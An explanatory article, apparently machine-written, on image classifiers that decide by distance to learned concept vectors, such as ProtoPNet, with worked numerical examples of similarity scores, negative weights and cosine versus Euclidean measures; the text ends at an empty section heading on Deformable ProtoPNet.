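# Image classifiers that decide by distance to concept vectors: how they work, how accurate they are and where they fail

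## Image classifiers, latent spaces and concept vectors

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as species of bird or models of car. Nearly all image classifiers in use today are neural networks, which compute their outputs through long chains of simple arithmetic steps. Training adjusts the constants in those steps until the outputs fit a large collection of labelled pictures. Such a network can name a sparrow correctly, but a person can't tell why it chose that answer by looking at the millions of numbers inside it. One family of classifiers makes the reason part of the computation. During training, the model learns a set of vectors (lists of numbers), each meant to represent a visual concept such as a striped wing or a round headlight. It then computes every prediction from how close parts of the picture are to those vectors.

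### Backbone and head

Most image classifiers work in two stages. A large first stage, the backbone, turns the picture into vectors. A much smaller second stage, the head, turns those vectors into one score per class. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, write the split as a formula. The backbone computes a vector h from the picture. The head holds a weight vector w and a constant b (the bias) for each class, and the score for class c is

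score(c) = w(c) · h + b(c)

The dot stands for the dot product, which is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. These scores are called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results for all classes.

An image classifier usually computes a grid of vectors before the single vector h. ProtoPNet, a bird classifier that Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2018), takes in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Its backbone returns a 7 by 7 grid of 49 patch vectors, each with 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version. The grid keeps the layout of the picture, so the patch vector in the top left corner corresponds roughly to the top left corner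 of the photograph. An ordinary network typically averages the 49 vectors into one before the head, which loses most of the information about where things were in the picture. ProtoPNet keeps them separate so that its head can compare a concept with each part of the picture.

### Latent space, distance and dot product

A vector of 512 numbers is a point in a space of 512 dimensions. The space that holds the vectors from a given stage of the network is called that stage's latent space. The distance between two vectors in this space is not the same as the distance between the pictures they represent. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) point out in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* that an unconstrained backbone can turn an arbitrarily small change in a picture into an arbitrarily large change in its position in latent space.

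In this research, a concept most commonly means a notion that people can describe in ordinary language. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples "ear", "fluffy" and "fluffy ear". A concept vector is a vector in latent space that represents such a notion, either as a point or as a direction. If it is a point, typically the centre of a cluster, a patch shows the concept when the patch's vector lies near that point. If it is a direction, the relevant measure is how far the patch's vector extends along it. A prototype is a concept vector of the point kind that represents an example or part of an example, and it is usually illustrated by a patch of a training image.

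Distance and dot product can disagree about which concept vector best matches a patch. For example, the patch vector z = (2, 2) is closer to the concept vector p = (2, 1) than to q = (6, 1), with straight-line distances of 1 and √17 ≈ 4.1. But its dot product with p is 2×2 + 2×1 = 6, while its dot product with q is 2×6 + 2×1 = 14. The dot product favours q because q is longer. If p and q are both scaled to length 1, the dot products become 2.68 for p and 2.30 for q, the distances become 1.91 and 2.10, and both measures favour p.

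This is no accident of the numbers chosen. For any patch vector z and concept vector p,

‖z − p‖² = ‖z‖² + ‖p‖² − 2 z · p

where the double bars mean length. The term ‖z‖² is the same whichever concept vector z meets. If all concept vectors have equal length, ‖p‖² is the same too, and the nearest concept vector is always the one with the largest dot product. Since distance falls as two vectors approach each other, models usually convert it into a similarity score, a number that rises with closeness.

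### Three conditions

Plenty of classifiers compute a distance somewhere. The architectures at issue here satisfy three conditions together:

1. **Sole route.** The prediction passes only through similarities between the image's latent vectors and the concept vectors. Nothing else from the backbone reaches the class scores.
2. **Inspection.** A person can examine each concept vector, through a picture, a set of examples or a name that belongs to it.
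3. **Simple rule.** The similarities combine into class scores by a calculation that a person can follow, such as a weighted sum.

*This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on models of this type, gives nearly the same grounds for calling ProtoPNet interpretable: its decision layer is simple and linear, its decisions rest solely on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful and representative parts of the data. The last ground requires more than being able to inspect the prototypes. Early models learned prototypes that showed background, such as a patch of sky behind a bird. A person can see this fault by inspecting the prototype, so such a model meets the inspection condition but not the last ground.

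None of the conditions applies to the backbone, which holds nearly all of the network's parameters. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) accept this in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, writing that a person may be unable to follow the mapping from picture to concept but may still be able to verify by eye that the network has picked out a particular concept. The explanation therefore covers only the last step, from similarities to class scores. Checking the earlier steps depends on someone looking at two patches and judging whether they match.

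### The ordinary linear head

The standard head comes close to meeting this definition. It also compares a latent vector with one stored vector per class and picks the class with the highest result. If the stored vectors have equal lengths and the biases are equal, ranking the classes by dot product gives the same order as ranking them by distance, nearest first.

The two kinds of head are related even when the vectors have unequal lengths. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017), a paper on learning new classes from a handful of examples, shows that scoring each class by the negative squared distance to a prototype c is equivalent to using a linear head. The term ‖z‖² is the same for every class, so it drops out of the comparison and leaves 2c · z − c · c, which has weight vector 2c and bias −c · c. The bias offsets the advantage that long vectors have in the dot product. In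 the example above, the score is 7 for p and −9 for q, so the model chooses p, as it does by distance.

Trained heads behave much like this in practice. In *Supervised Classification Heads as Semantic Prototypes*, Méndez, Confalonieri and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) took five networks whose heads cover a very large set of classes and selected the weight vectors for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs. They classified the same pictures both with the dot product plus bias and with only the cosine of the angle between the latent vector and the weight vector, which ignores length and bias. Using only the cosine lowered accuracy by between 0.5 and 1.0 percentage points (from 82.71% to 82.10% for the network BEiT), so nearly everything the head had learned about a class was in the direction of its weight vector.

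Papyan and colleagues had already described a tendency, which they named neural collapse, that helps to explain this. They trained three types of network on seven datasets, continuing well after the networks had stopped making errors on the training pictures. The latent vectors of each class moved closer to their average, the weight vectors lined up with those averages, and the head came closer to simply picking the class whose average was nearest. Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026) write in *Neural Collapse by Design* that ordinary training rarely reaches full collapse, because a network can keep lowering its training loss by lengthening vectors without improving the angles between them. When they fixed all lengths at 1 and changed the training loss accordingly, their networks scored 95% or higher on measures of collapse.

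So the linear head satisfies the sole-route and simple-rule conditions but fails the inspection condition. Training produces the weight vectors, and a weight vector need not correspond to any picture. The training pictures nearest to it can be looked up, but they are different points in latent space, and the prediction depends on the weight vector. Even a perfect view of the weight vector would explain little, because with one vector per class the explanation is "a sparrow, because it is close to the sparrow vector", which repeats the answer. Full neural collapse would make this worse, because every picture of a sparrow would have the same last-layer vector, with no trace of a beak or a wing bar left to compare.

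ProtoPNet therefore differs from a linear head less in its geometry than in a constraint on its vectors. Each class has several prototypes that stand for parts, and a projection step replaces each learned prototype with the nearest patch vector from the training images. After projection, the vector used in the calculation corresponds exactly to the image patch shown on the screen. That patch may still not make sense to a person. Khan and colleagues note that when a classifier assigns an image to its nearest prototype, its decisions are interpretable as long as the prototypes are.

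### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores every training example, finds the k examples closest to a new one, and assigns the majority class among them, so its head has no learned vectors. On images, this works best in the latent space of a trained backbone. *Growing to See* (2026) describes a current recipe for ImageNet that stores one vector for each of the 1,281,167 training pictures, ranks these vectors by cosine similarity to the new picture's vector, and takes a weighted vote among the closest 10, 20, 100 or 200, with more similar ones counting more.

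This nominally meets all three conditions. The prediction depends only on similarities, a vote is a simple rule, and every stored vector comes from a real photograph. It is the hardest case for the definition. The problem is again that it is hard to inspect, though here that is partly a matter of degree. A person can look at any one of the 1.28 million pictures but not at all of them, and a single prediction may rest on 200. The classifier also compares whole pictures, which Rudin and colleagues say makes little sense because a new image may resemble one known image in some respects and a different image in others. They add that the closest examples need not be good representatives of their class.

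Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, call the usual view of these classifiers as "self-interpretable" overly simplistic. An example with hundreds or thousands of features does not show which of them mattered. In one of their test cases, the classifier correctly labels a handwritten 4 because its nearest neighbour is a 4. The smallest change that would make the classifier label it a 9 involves 13 of the 784 pixels, at the places where the two digits differ in shape. Looking at the neighbour alone would not have identified those pixels. Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, built a method that traces nearest-neighbour predictions back to individual input features, which would be unnecessary if a list of neighbours were enough to explain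 a prediction.

The same concern applies to prototypes, though less strongly. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) makes the general point that a user who cannot see why two cases count as similar will hardly accept one as an explanation of the other. A small set of learned part prototypes reduces the number of comparisons and narrows each one to a region, but does not explain why a region matches a prototype.

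### Concept activation vectors

To make a concept activation vector, by contrast, a person chooses a concept first and then finds a vector for it. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) start from a trained network and a concept such as "striped". The person collects some pictures of striped things (about 30 were enough in some of their experiments) and a set of random pictures. The network turns both sets into latent vectors, and a small linear classifier learns to separate the two groups. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to the dividing surface and points to the striped side.

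To test whether stripes matter when a model classifies zebras, Kim and colleagues move the latent vector of a zebra picture slightly in the direction of the stripes concept vector and calculate whether the zebra logit rises. The concept's score for the class is the share of zebra pictures for which the logit rises. Kim and colleagues found, for example, that red matters for classifying fire engines.

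A concept activation vector is easy to inspect because people chose the examples that define it. However, it fails the sole-route condition because the network's predictions don't depend on it. The network was already making them before anyone chose stripes as a concept, and deleting the vector would change none of them.

A concept vector may be meaningless, because any two groups of pictures yield one, even two random groups, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore repeat the fitting, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from one half. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) likewise stresses that the result depends on which random pictures were used and on chance in the classifier's training. The method also assumes that a flat surface in the latent space can separate the concept from its absence,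 and that the concept's examples are alike enough for one vector to capture most of their meaning (Walker, *Concept Boundary Vectors*, 2024). A network trained without regard to the concept may not satisfy either assumption. Concept Whitening, a later method, addresses this by aligning the latent space with named concepts during training.

### Inherently interpretable and post-hoc

Concept activation vectors provide post-hoc explanations, which people make afterwards for models that have none built in. A model is inherently interpretable if the explanation is the calculation that produced the prediction.

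The training images shown with a classifier's decision can be the basis for that decision or an illustration added afterwards. Suppose a screen shows a doctor the five training scans nearest to a new one. If the classifier took a vote among those five, they determined its decision. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) proposes a similar classifier, which uses the neighbours in the latent space of every layer. If an ordinary linear head made the decision, the five scans are an illustration looked up later, a practice that *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) describes as post-hoc explanation by example. The illustration may be apt, but nothing guarantees it, and most of the neighbours could even belong to a different class from the one predicted.

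That missing guarantee is the main reason for wanting the inherent kind. A post-hoc explanation needs separate evidence that it matches the model, and that evidence may show that it doesn't. Saliency maps, for example, colour the pixels that supposedly mattered most. Kim and colleagues cite work in which networks with randomised parameters produced maps similar to those of trained networks. Such maps hardly depend on what the network has learned, so they cannot explain it.

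The practical reason to make a model interpretable is to find its faults. A black box is a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. It can give right answers for wrong reasons and then fail on new data. Rudin and colleagues imagine a breast-cancer model with a prototype that shows text, perhaps a patient number left on some of the training scans. A doctor who saw that prototype would know at once that something was wrong. Interpretability may well lower trust in this way, and they count that as part of its purpose. Rudin's wider case against black boxes in high-stakes decisions builds on such examples.

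Kim and colleagues observe that switching to an inherently interpretable model can take considerable resources for anyone who already has a black box that works well, whereas a post-hoc method needs no retraining. Even Rudin and colleagues see little need for interpretability in low-stakes uses such as advertising. Elhadri and colleagues report that part-prototype models have not yet become a competitive alternative to post-hoc methods in practice.

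### The datasets

Much of the evidence on these models comes from fine-grained classification, the task of telling similar classes apart, where a person would also point to details. The CUB-200-2011 dataset contains photographs of 200 bird species. Stanford Cars covers 196 car models, many of which differ only in details of the bodywork. Stanford Dogs has 120 dog breeds, Oxford Pets has 37 breeds of cat and dog, and Oxford Flowers, which Nilsback and Zisserman published in 2008, has 102 kinds of flower. The usual version of ImageNet is much larger and broader. It has 1,000 classes, ranging from animals to household objects, and 50,000 validation pictures in addition to the training set.

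Several of these benchmarks are no longer difficult for a strong black box. A linear head on the backbone of *DINOv3* (2025), which has seven billion parameters and learned from images without labels, reaches 92.4% on CUB-200-2011, 95.0% on Stanford Cars, 97.0% on Oxford Pets and 99.7% on Oxford Flowers. An interpretable model with a small backbone can fall short of those figures for reasons unrelated to its concept vectors. Measuring how much accuracy a model loses by using concept vectors therefore requires a matched baseline, which is a black-box network with the same backbone, data and training procedure.

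## From distances to a class score

ProtoPNet's closest predecessor compared whole pictures with its prototypes. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes this classifier, which was built for handwritten digits. Its backbone compresses each 28-by-28-pixel picture into a latent vector of 40 numbers. The classifier also stores 15 prototypes, which are vectors of the same length, and computes the squared distance from the picture's vector to each of them. Each digit's logit is a weighted sum of the 15 distances, and softmax turns the ten logits into probabilities.

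The weights that matter most in this sum are negative, because a raw distance grows as the match gets worse. For example, the distance to a prototype that looks like an 8 has a weight of −20.45 in the logit for 8, so a picture far from that prototype gets a much larger deduction from that logit than a picture close to it. Large distances push down the logits of nine digits, and the classifier predicts the digit whose logit is reduced least. When Li and colleagues gave it a picture of a 6, the three nearest prototypes all looked like a 6, and the predicted probability of a 6 was 99.99%. Some prototypes are less clearly tied to one digit. One that looks like a 2 has more strongly negative weights for 7 (−4.82) and 8 (−4.14) than for 2 (−2.69).

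### The decoder and why it failed on photographs

A latent vector has no appearance of its own, so Li and colleagues trained a second network, the decoder, to rebuild each training picture from its latent vector. The decoder can then turn a prototype into a picture. Two extra terms in the training loss help make that picture realistic. The first pulls every prototype towards the latent vector of at least one training picture, and the second pulls every training picture's latent vector towards at least one prototype. Li and colleagues tried leaving these terms out on a set of computer-rendered cars, where the task was to name the viewing angle. The decoded prototypes did not look like real cars without the first term, and some prototypes came out similar to each other without the second.

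The design lost little accuracy on such simple pictures. It reached 99.22% on the digits, compared with 99.23% for an ordinary network, and 93.5% on the cars, compared with 94.2% for a version without the interpretable parts.

Chen and colleagues report that when this kind of model is trained on the bird photographs of CUB-200-2011, its decoder fails to produce realistic prototype images. There were signs of the problem in the easier datasets, where the decoded cars all had the same average colour and decoded prototypes of clothing lost details such as stripes and collars. Li and colleagues took this to mean that the model had learned which information was important. That is reasonable if the task is to tell a shirt from a shoe, but two bird species may differ only in a stripe. Bird photographs also vary in pose, lighting and background, unlike the digits, which are centred and cut out from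 their surroundings. The decoder has to draw all of that variation from one vector.

Even a sharp picture from a decoder can mislead. In *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks*, García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu (2025) trained a small model with four prototypes to separate the digit 0 from all other digits, and it reached 99.83% accuracy. One prototype decoded to a clear 0, and the twelve test pictures nearest to it were all zeros, but the weights in the head tied it to the class of other digits, with a share of 66%. The model still classified those zeros correctly, because in a sum of raw distances a prototype contributes less the closer the picture is to it, which leaves the decision to the other prototypes. In a related experiment, García-Cuesta and colleagues froze the prototypes at random values, and the decoder still drew sharp digits. The sharpness came from training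 the networks around the prototypes, so it didn't show that the prototypes had learned anything.

### ProtoPNet's calculation

Chen and colleagues dropped the decoder because projection already ties each prototype to a patch of a real training photograph. Each prototype represents a part and belongs to one class. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) report in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* that the original implementation used ten prototypes per class, which makes 2,000 for the 200 bird species.

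The calculation begins with the grid of 49 patch vectors. For each patch vector z and each prototype p, the model computes the squared distance

d² = ‖z − p‖²

which comes to 98,000 squared distances for one picture. Each of them condenses 128 or more separate differences into one number. It records how far apart the two vectors are but not in which entries they differ, so two patches can be equally far from a prototype for quite different reasons.

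A similarity function then turns every squared distance into a similarity score:

s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here log is the natural logarithm and ε is a tiny positive constant. Nauta and colleagues explain that ε prevents a division by zero when a patch matches a prototype exactly. A smaller distance always gives a higher score, so this step preserves the ranking of the patches. Each prototype now has a 7 by 7 map of scores, with one score for each position in the grid.

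The model keeps only the highest score from each map. Chen and colleagues interpret this score as how strongly the prototypical part is present somewhere in the picture. In one of their examples, the head of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 1.993 against a prototype of its own species' head and 0.697 against a prototype of a field sparrow's head.

Taking the maximum discards more information than any other step in the head, because the remaining 48 scores have no influence on the prediction. The result is the same whether a striped wing appears in the middle of the picture or in a corner, and whether the picture contains one such wing or five. The head also ignores how the parts are arranged, so the scores don't change if the best match for the beak lies beside the best match for the tail. Two prototypes can have their best match in the same patch, and both scores then count. A patch vector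 may still carry some information about its surroundings, since the backbone computes it from more than one small square of the picture.

A later network for breast scans, described in *Interpretable Mammographic Image Classification using Case-Based Reasoning and Deep Learning* (2021), classifies the margin of a mass and replaces the maximum with the average of the highest scores. *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability* (2023) reports that the network averages the top 5%, which is about ten positions on its 14 by 14 grid. Suppose one scan has a single position with a score of 4 and zeros elsewhere, and another has ten positions with a score of 4. The maximum is 4 for both scans, but the average of the top ten is 0.4 for the first and 4 for the second. Averaging seems sensible for a margin, which runs all the way round a mass, although the result still doesn't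 depend on where the ten positions are.

After the maximum, ProtoPNet has one score per prototype, and a weighted sum of these gives the logit for each class c:

logit(c) = w(c,1) s₁ + w(c,2) s₂ + … + w(c,m) s_m

where m is the number of prototypes and w(c,j) is the weight of prototype j for class c. There is no bias. Chen and colleagues compare the result to a scoring sheet, on which each prototype earns points for a class. The total alone does not show whether one excellent match or several moderate ones produced it, but a person can read the separate terms.

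The last step, softmax, depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 6.32 and 2.54 give the same probabilities as logits of 3.79 and 0.01. A high probability therefore means only that one class matched better than the others, and the match itself may be poor. If every patch lies very far from every prototype, though, all the scores are close to zero and the probabilities are nearly equal.

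### A worked example

An example model has two classes, A and B, with two prototypes each, and ε = 0.0001. The table shows the squared distance from each prototype to the nearest patch vector in one picture, and the resulting score.

| Prototype | Squared distance | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.02 | 3.93 |
| A2 | 0.10 | 2.40 |
| B1 | 0.31 | 1.44 |
| B2 | 0.50 | 1.10 |

For A1, the fraction inside the logarithm is 1.02 / 0.0201, or about 50.7, and its logarithm is 3.93. Suppose each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the other. The logit for A is then 3.93 + 2.40, or 6.32 (added before rounding), and the logit for B is 1.44 + 1.10 = 2.54. Raising e to these powers gives about 556 and 12.7, so the probability of A is 556 / (556 + 12.7), or about 98%.

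Without A1, A would score 2.40 and B 2.54, so the model would predict B. The patch that matched A1 is therefore the first thing to check for anyone who doubts the prediction.

### How the logarithm rewards near-exact matches

A1's squared distance is one fifth of A2's, but both are small compared with those of B1 and B2. The logarithm makes the score more sensitive to changes in distance when the distance is small. Moving a patch from a squared distance of 0.10 to 0.02 raises its score by 1.53, while the same change from 0.39 to 0.31 raises it by only 0.17.

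*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) rewrites the function as log(1 / (d² + ε) + 1) to reduce rounding errors. The values are practically the same, and this form makes the shape easier to see. At long range the fraction is close to zero, and so is the score. At short range the fraction is large, and the score climbs by roughly two points each time the squared distance shrinks to a tenth, until ε stops the climb:

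| Squared distance | Similarity score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 2.40 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 0.001 | 6.81 |
| 0.0001 | 8.52 |
| 0 | 9.21 |

The highest possible score is log(1/ε), about 9.2 for this ε. A photograph reaches it when one of its patch vectors is identical to the prototype. After projection, this is true of the training photograph that supplied the prototype, but a new photograph will hardly ever match exactly. Chen and colleagues show a red-bellied woodpecker whose head scores 6.499 against a prototype of its class and whose wing scores 4.392 against another. If ε is 0.0001, those scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.0014 and 0.012.

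One near-exact match can therefore outweigh several good ones. If the squared distance for B1 in the worked example fell from 0.31 to 0.0001, B1 alone would score 8.52, more than A1 and A2 together, and the model would predict B. Such a match is helpful if the prototype shows a mark that only one species has, but harmful if it shows a patch of sky, since sky in a new photograph may match it very closely.

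According to *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), ProtoTree, a related model that arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, converts the same distance, d, into a similarity of e^(−d²). This function has a maximum of 1, and squared distances of 0.02 and 0.10 give 0.98 and 0.90, so a near-exact match scores only slightly higher than a good one, unlike with ProtoPNet's logarithm. According to *This Looks Like Those* (2023), earlier prototype-based classifiers used either that logarithm or cosine similarity.

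### Negative evidence

In the worked example, class B's prototypes had no effect on the logit for A. ProtoPNet starts training with a different arrangement, in which a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. With these weights the two logits become

logit(A) = 6.32 − 0.5 × 2.54 = 5.05

logit(B) = 2.54 − 0.5 × 6.32 = −0.62

and the probability of A rises from about 98% to 99.7%. The gap between the logits has grown from 3.78 to 5.68, exactly one and a half times.

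The same factor applies with any number of classes. If S(c) is the sum of the scores of class c's own prototypes and T is the sum over all prototypes, the logit for c is S(c) − 0.5 (T − S(c)), which equals 1.5 S(c) − 0.5 T. T is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. A uniform weight of −0.5 on other classes' prototypes therefore makes the probabilities more extreme without changing which class scores highest.

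Negative weights do make the explanation worse. Suppose a leaf hides the part of the bird that resembled class B, and the total for B falls from 2.54 to 1.00. With negative weights, the logit for A rises from 5.05 to 5.82, although the picture contains no more evidence of A than before. With weights of zero, it stays at 6.32. Chen and colleagues want their model to rely less on this kind of reasoning, in which a bird belongs to one species because it lacks the parts of another. Few people would accept "it has no red crest" as a reason for calling a bird a sparrow, because many other birds have no red crest either. The digit classifier of Li and colleagues worked entirely by this kind of elimination.

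Negative weights also add many terms to each logit. If only the class's own prototypes count, a logit has ten terms, but with 200 species and ten prototypes each, it has 2,000 if every prototype counts, too many for a person to check. In the last stage of training, Chen and colleagues therefore adjust the weights of the head while penalizing the size of every weight between a prototype and a class it doesn't belong to, so that these weights end up close to zero. This stage leaves the prototypes and the latent space unchanged, and Chen and colleagues report that it also improves accuracy. Because the weights no longer have to be uniform, the adjustment can change which class scores highest.

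### Drawing the heat map and the prototype

ProtoPNet puts pictures beside the numbers on the scoring sheet, using the map of 49 scores that each prototype has before the maximum is taken. To show where a new photograph matches a prototype, the program enlarges the 7 by 7 map to the photograph's 224 by 224 pixels. *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* specifies cubic interpolation for this, a standard way of filling in values smoothly between known points. The program then lays the enlarged map over the photograph in colour to make a heat map. The heat map's smooth transitions probably come from the enlargement, as *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024) points out, since the original map has only one value for each square of 32 by 32 pixels.

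To mark a region, the program finds the 95th percentile of the values in the enlarged map and draws the smallest rectangle that encloses every pixel at or above it. The pixels that meet this threshold cover 5% of the photograph, about 2,500 pixels or two and a half grid squares. The rectangle may be larger, for instance if the high values lie in two separate places. Because the threshold depends on the map's own values, every prototype gets a rectangle in every photograph, even if its best score is poor, and only the score shows how strong the match is.

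The program makes the picture of the prototype in the same way. It runs the training photograph that supplied the prototype through the network, enlarges the prototype's map of scores, draws the rectangle and cuts out what lies inside. Each row of the explanation pairs a cutout from a training photograph with a marked region of the new one. For the red-bellied woodpecker, one row pairs a head with a head, and another pairs a wing with a wing.

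## Euclidean distance, cosine similarity and probability densities

ProtoPNet measures closeness by Euclidean (straight-line) distance, but the rest of its head would work with any score that rises as a patch vector approaches a prototype. Of the 15 models that Li, Rudolf and colleagues (2026) list in *HyperPG*, seven use Euclidean distance, five use cosine similarity, two treat each prototype as a probability density, and one, TesNet, uses a close relative of cosine similarity.

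### What each measure treats as the same

Euclidean distance takes in every difference between two vectors, including a difference in length. The vectors that lie equally close to a prototype form a sphere around it. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(z, p) = (z · p) / (‖z‖ ‖p‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. It divides the dot product by the vectors' lengths, so z, 2z and 10z all have the same similarity to p. Vectors with the same similarity to p form a cone around p with its tip at the origin.

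Euclidean distance and cosine similarity can rank the same prototypes in opposite orders. For example, the prototypes p = (8, 6) and q = (3, 4) are at Euclidean distances of 5 and 1.41 from the patch vector z = (4, 3), so q ranks first. Their cosine similarities to z are 1 and 0.96, so p ranks first by that measure, because it points in the same direction as z, although it is twice as long.

Which answer is better depends on what length means in the latent space. If each entry measures how strongly one visual feature is present, p has the same mix of features as z at twice the strength, and q has a slightly different mix. A hazy photograph of a wing might have roughly the same mix as a sharp one at lower strength, and then cosine similarity gives the better answer. But if length distinguishes a real wing from a faint smudge, cosine similarity discards useful information.

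### Unit vectors

The disagreement disappears when all vectors have length 1. In the earlier formula for squared distance, both length terms are then 1 and the dot product equals the cosine, which leaves

‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2 cos(x, y)

Euclidean distance and cosine similarity therefore rank pairs of length-1 vectors in the same order. In the example, scaling to length 1 turns both z and p into (0.8, 0.6) and q into (0.6, 0.8). The squared distance from z is then 0 for p and 2 − 2 × 0.96 = 0.08 for q, so p is the better match by both measures. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) uses this identity to argue that the problems blamed on cosine similarity come from not normalising the vectors (scaling them to length 1).

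Some models normalise only the prototypes. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) points out that if such a model then uses the plain dot product, doubling a patch vector doubles its score. This doesn't change which prototype scores highest for a given patch. But the head also picks the best patch for each prototype, so a long patch vector can beat a shorter one that points closer to the prototype's direction.

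Even for unit vectors, two measures can produce the same ranking but different scores. The table compares cosine similarity with ProtoPNet's logarithmic score, again with ε = 0.0001.

| Angle | Cosine | Squared distance | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 9.21 |
| 2.6° | 0.999 | 0.002 | 6.17 |
| 8.1° | 0.99 | 0.02 | 3.93 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 90° | 0 | 2 | 0.41 |

As the angle shrinks from 8.1° to 0°, the logarithmic score more than doubles, while the cosine rises by only 0.01. So in a model that adds up cosines with similar weights, one near-exact match can't outweigh several good ones.

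Li, Rudolf and colleagues prefer cosine similarity for a different reason: they write that Euclidean distance discriminates poorly in spaces with many dimensions, and that the cosine avoids this. This argument is hard to accept as it stands because, by the identity, both measures carry the same information for vectors of unit length. Random vectors in several hundred dimensions are also nearly all close to perpendicular, so their cosines cluster near zero. Any advantage of the cosine has to come from ignoring length or from how the score affects training.

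### The triangle inequality

Ordinary distances satisfy the triangle inequality, which means the distance from x to z is at most the distance from x to y plus the distance from y to z. Cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, doesn't always satisfy it. For example, suppose three unit vectors lie in a plane at 0°, 45° and 90°. The cosine distance between each neighboring pair is 0.293, which adds up to 0.586, but the cosine distance between the first and last vectors is 1. The angles between these vectors do satisfy the inequality, since 45° + 45° = 90°.

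The triangle inequality for angles lets one measurement limit another. If a patch vector lies 20° from prototype p, and p lies 60° from prototype q, then the patch must lie between 40° and 80° from q. Its cosine with q is therefore between 0.17 and 0.77, and we know this without comparing the patch with q directly. This is why Soria and colleagues work with angles when they prove that a short list of similarities is enough to guarantee a prediction.

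### Prototypes with a spread

Euclidean distance and cosine similarity both apply the same yardstick to every prototype. Yet a species' beak may look almost the same in every photograph while its spread wing varies a great deal. A probability density allows for this, because the model learns a spread for each prototype along with its centre. The simplest version is a Gaussian, a bell-shaped density, with the same spread σ in every direction. In a latent space with D dimensions, its height at distance d from the centre is

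density = (2πσ²)^(−D/2) × e^(−d² / 2σ²)

The first factor lowers the peak of a wide density, since the total probability must equal 1. The second factor depends only on d/σ, the distance divided by the spread. The table gives the heights of a narrow and a wide density in two dimensions.

| Distance from centre | Height if σ = 0.5 | Height if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.637 | 0.040 |
| 0.5 | 0.386 | 0.039 |
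| 1 | 0.086 | 0.035 |
| 2 | 0.0002 | 0.024 |

A patch at distance 2 from both centres is four spreads from the narrow prototype and one spread from the wide one, so the wide prototype scores over a hundred times as high. At distance 0.5, the narrow prototype scores ten times as high as the wide one.

A Gaussian can also have a different spread in each direction, which turns the sphere of equally close vectors into an ellipsoid. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* notes that this takes more computation. With 128 dimensions, the matrix that holds the spreads has 8,256 separate entries for every prototype. The density's height at its centre is then about 10⁻⁵¹ for a spread of 1 and about 10⁷⁷ for a spread of 0.1. Soria and colleagues use the logarithm of the density, which keeps the numbers manageable.

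MGProto, a model by Wang, Chen and colleagues, represents each class by a mixture of Gaussian prototypes. The mixture is a weighted sum of densities, with weights that add up to 1, and describes how likely a patch vector is if the picture belongs to that class. According to *An Overview of Prototype Formulations*, the model fits its Gaussians by clustering, which alternates between assigning patch vectors to prototypes and refitting each prototype's centre and spread. A Bayesian calculation replaces the weighted sum in the head. It gives a class a higher probability the better that class's mixture accounts for the picture compared with the mixtures of the other classes.

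Mixture weights also show which prototypes can be removed. A prototype with a tiny weight accounts for little of its class, so in *This Probably Looks Exactly Like That*, Carmichael, Redgrave and colleagues (2024) discard prototypes whose weight falls below a threshold.

HyperPG (Li, Rudolf and colleagues) adds a spread to cosine similarity. Each prototype consists of a direction, called the anchor, a mean μ and a spread σ. The model computes the cosine between the patch vector and the anchor, and the score is the height at that cosine of a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ. Because a cosine always lies between −1 and 1, the model cuts the curve off at those limits and rescales the rest. If μ is 1, the score is highest when the patch vector points the same way as the anchor, and σ determines how quickly the score drops as the angle between them grows.

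If μ is 0.5, the best matches form a ring 60° away from the anchor. With a spread of 0.1, a vector in the anchor's own direction is five times the spread from the mean, so it scores almost nothing. Li, Rudolf and colleagues count such rings as a strength, because covering one would take infinitely many point prototypes. But rings also make the prototype harder to explain, because two patch vectors on opposite sides of the ring are 120° apart and both match perfectly, so no single training patch can show what the prototype stands for.

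*This Looks Like Those* achieves the same flexibility more simply. Its prototypes are balls in latent space, each with its own radius, and every training patch inside a ball counts as an equally good illustration of the concept. A person then sees several patches and has to work out what they share.

### Deformable ProtoPNet and the question of credit

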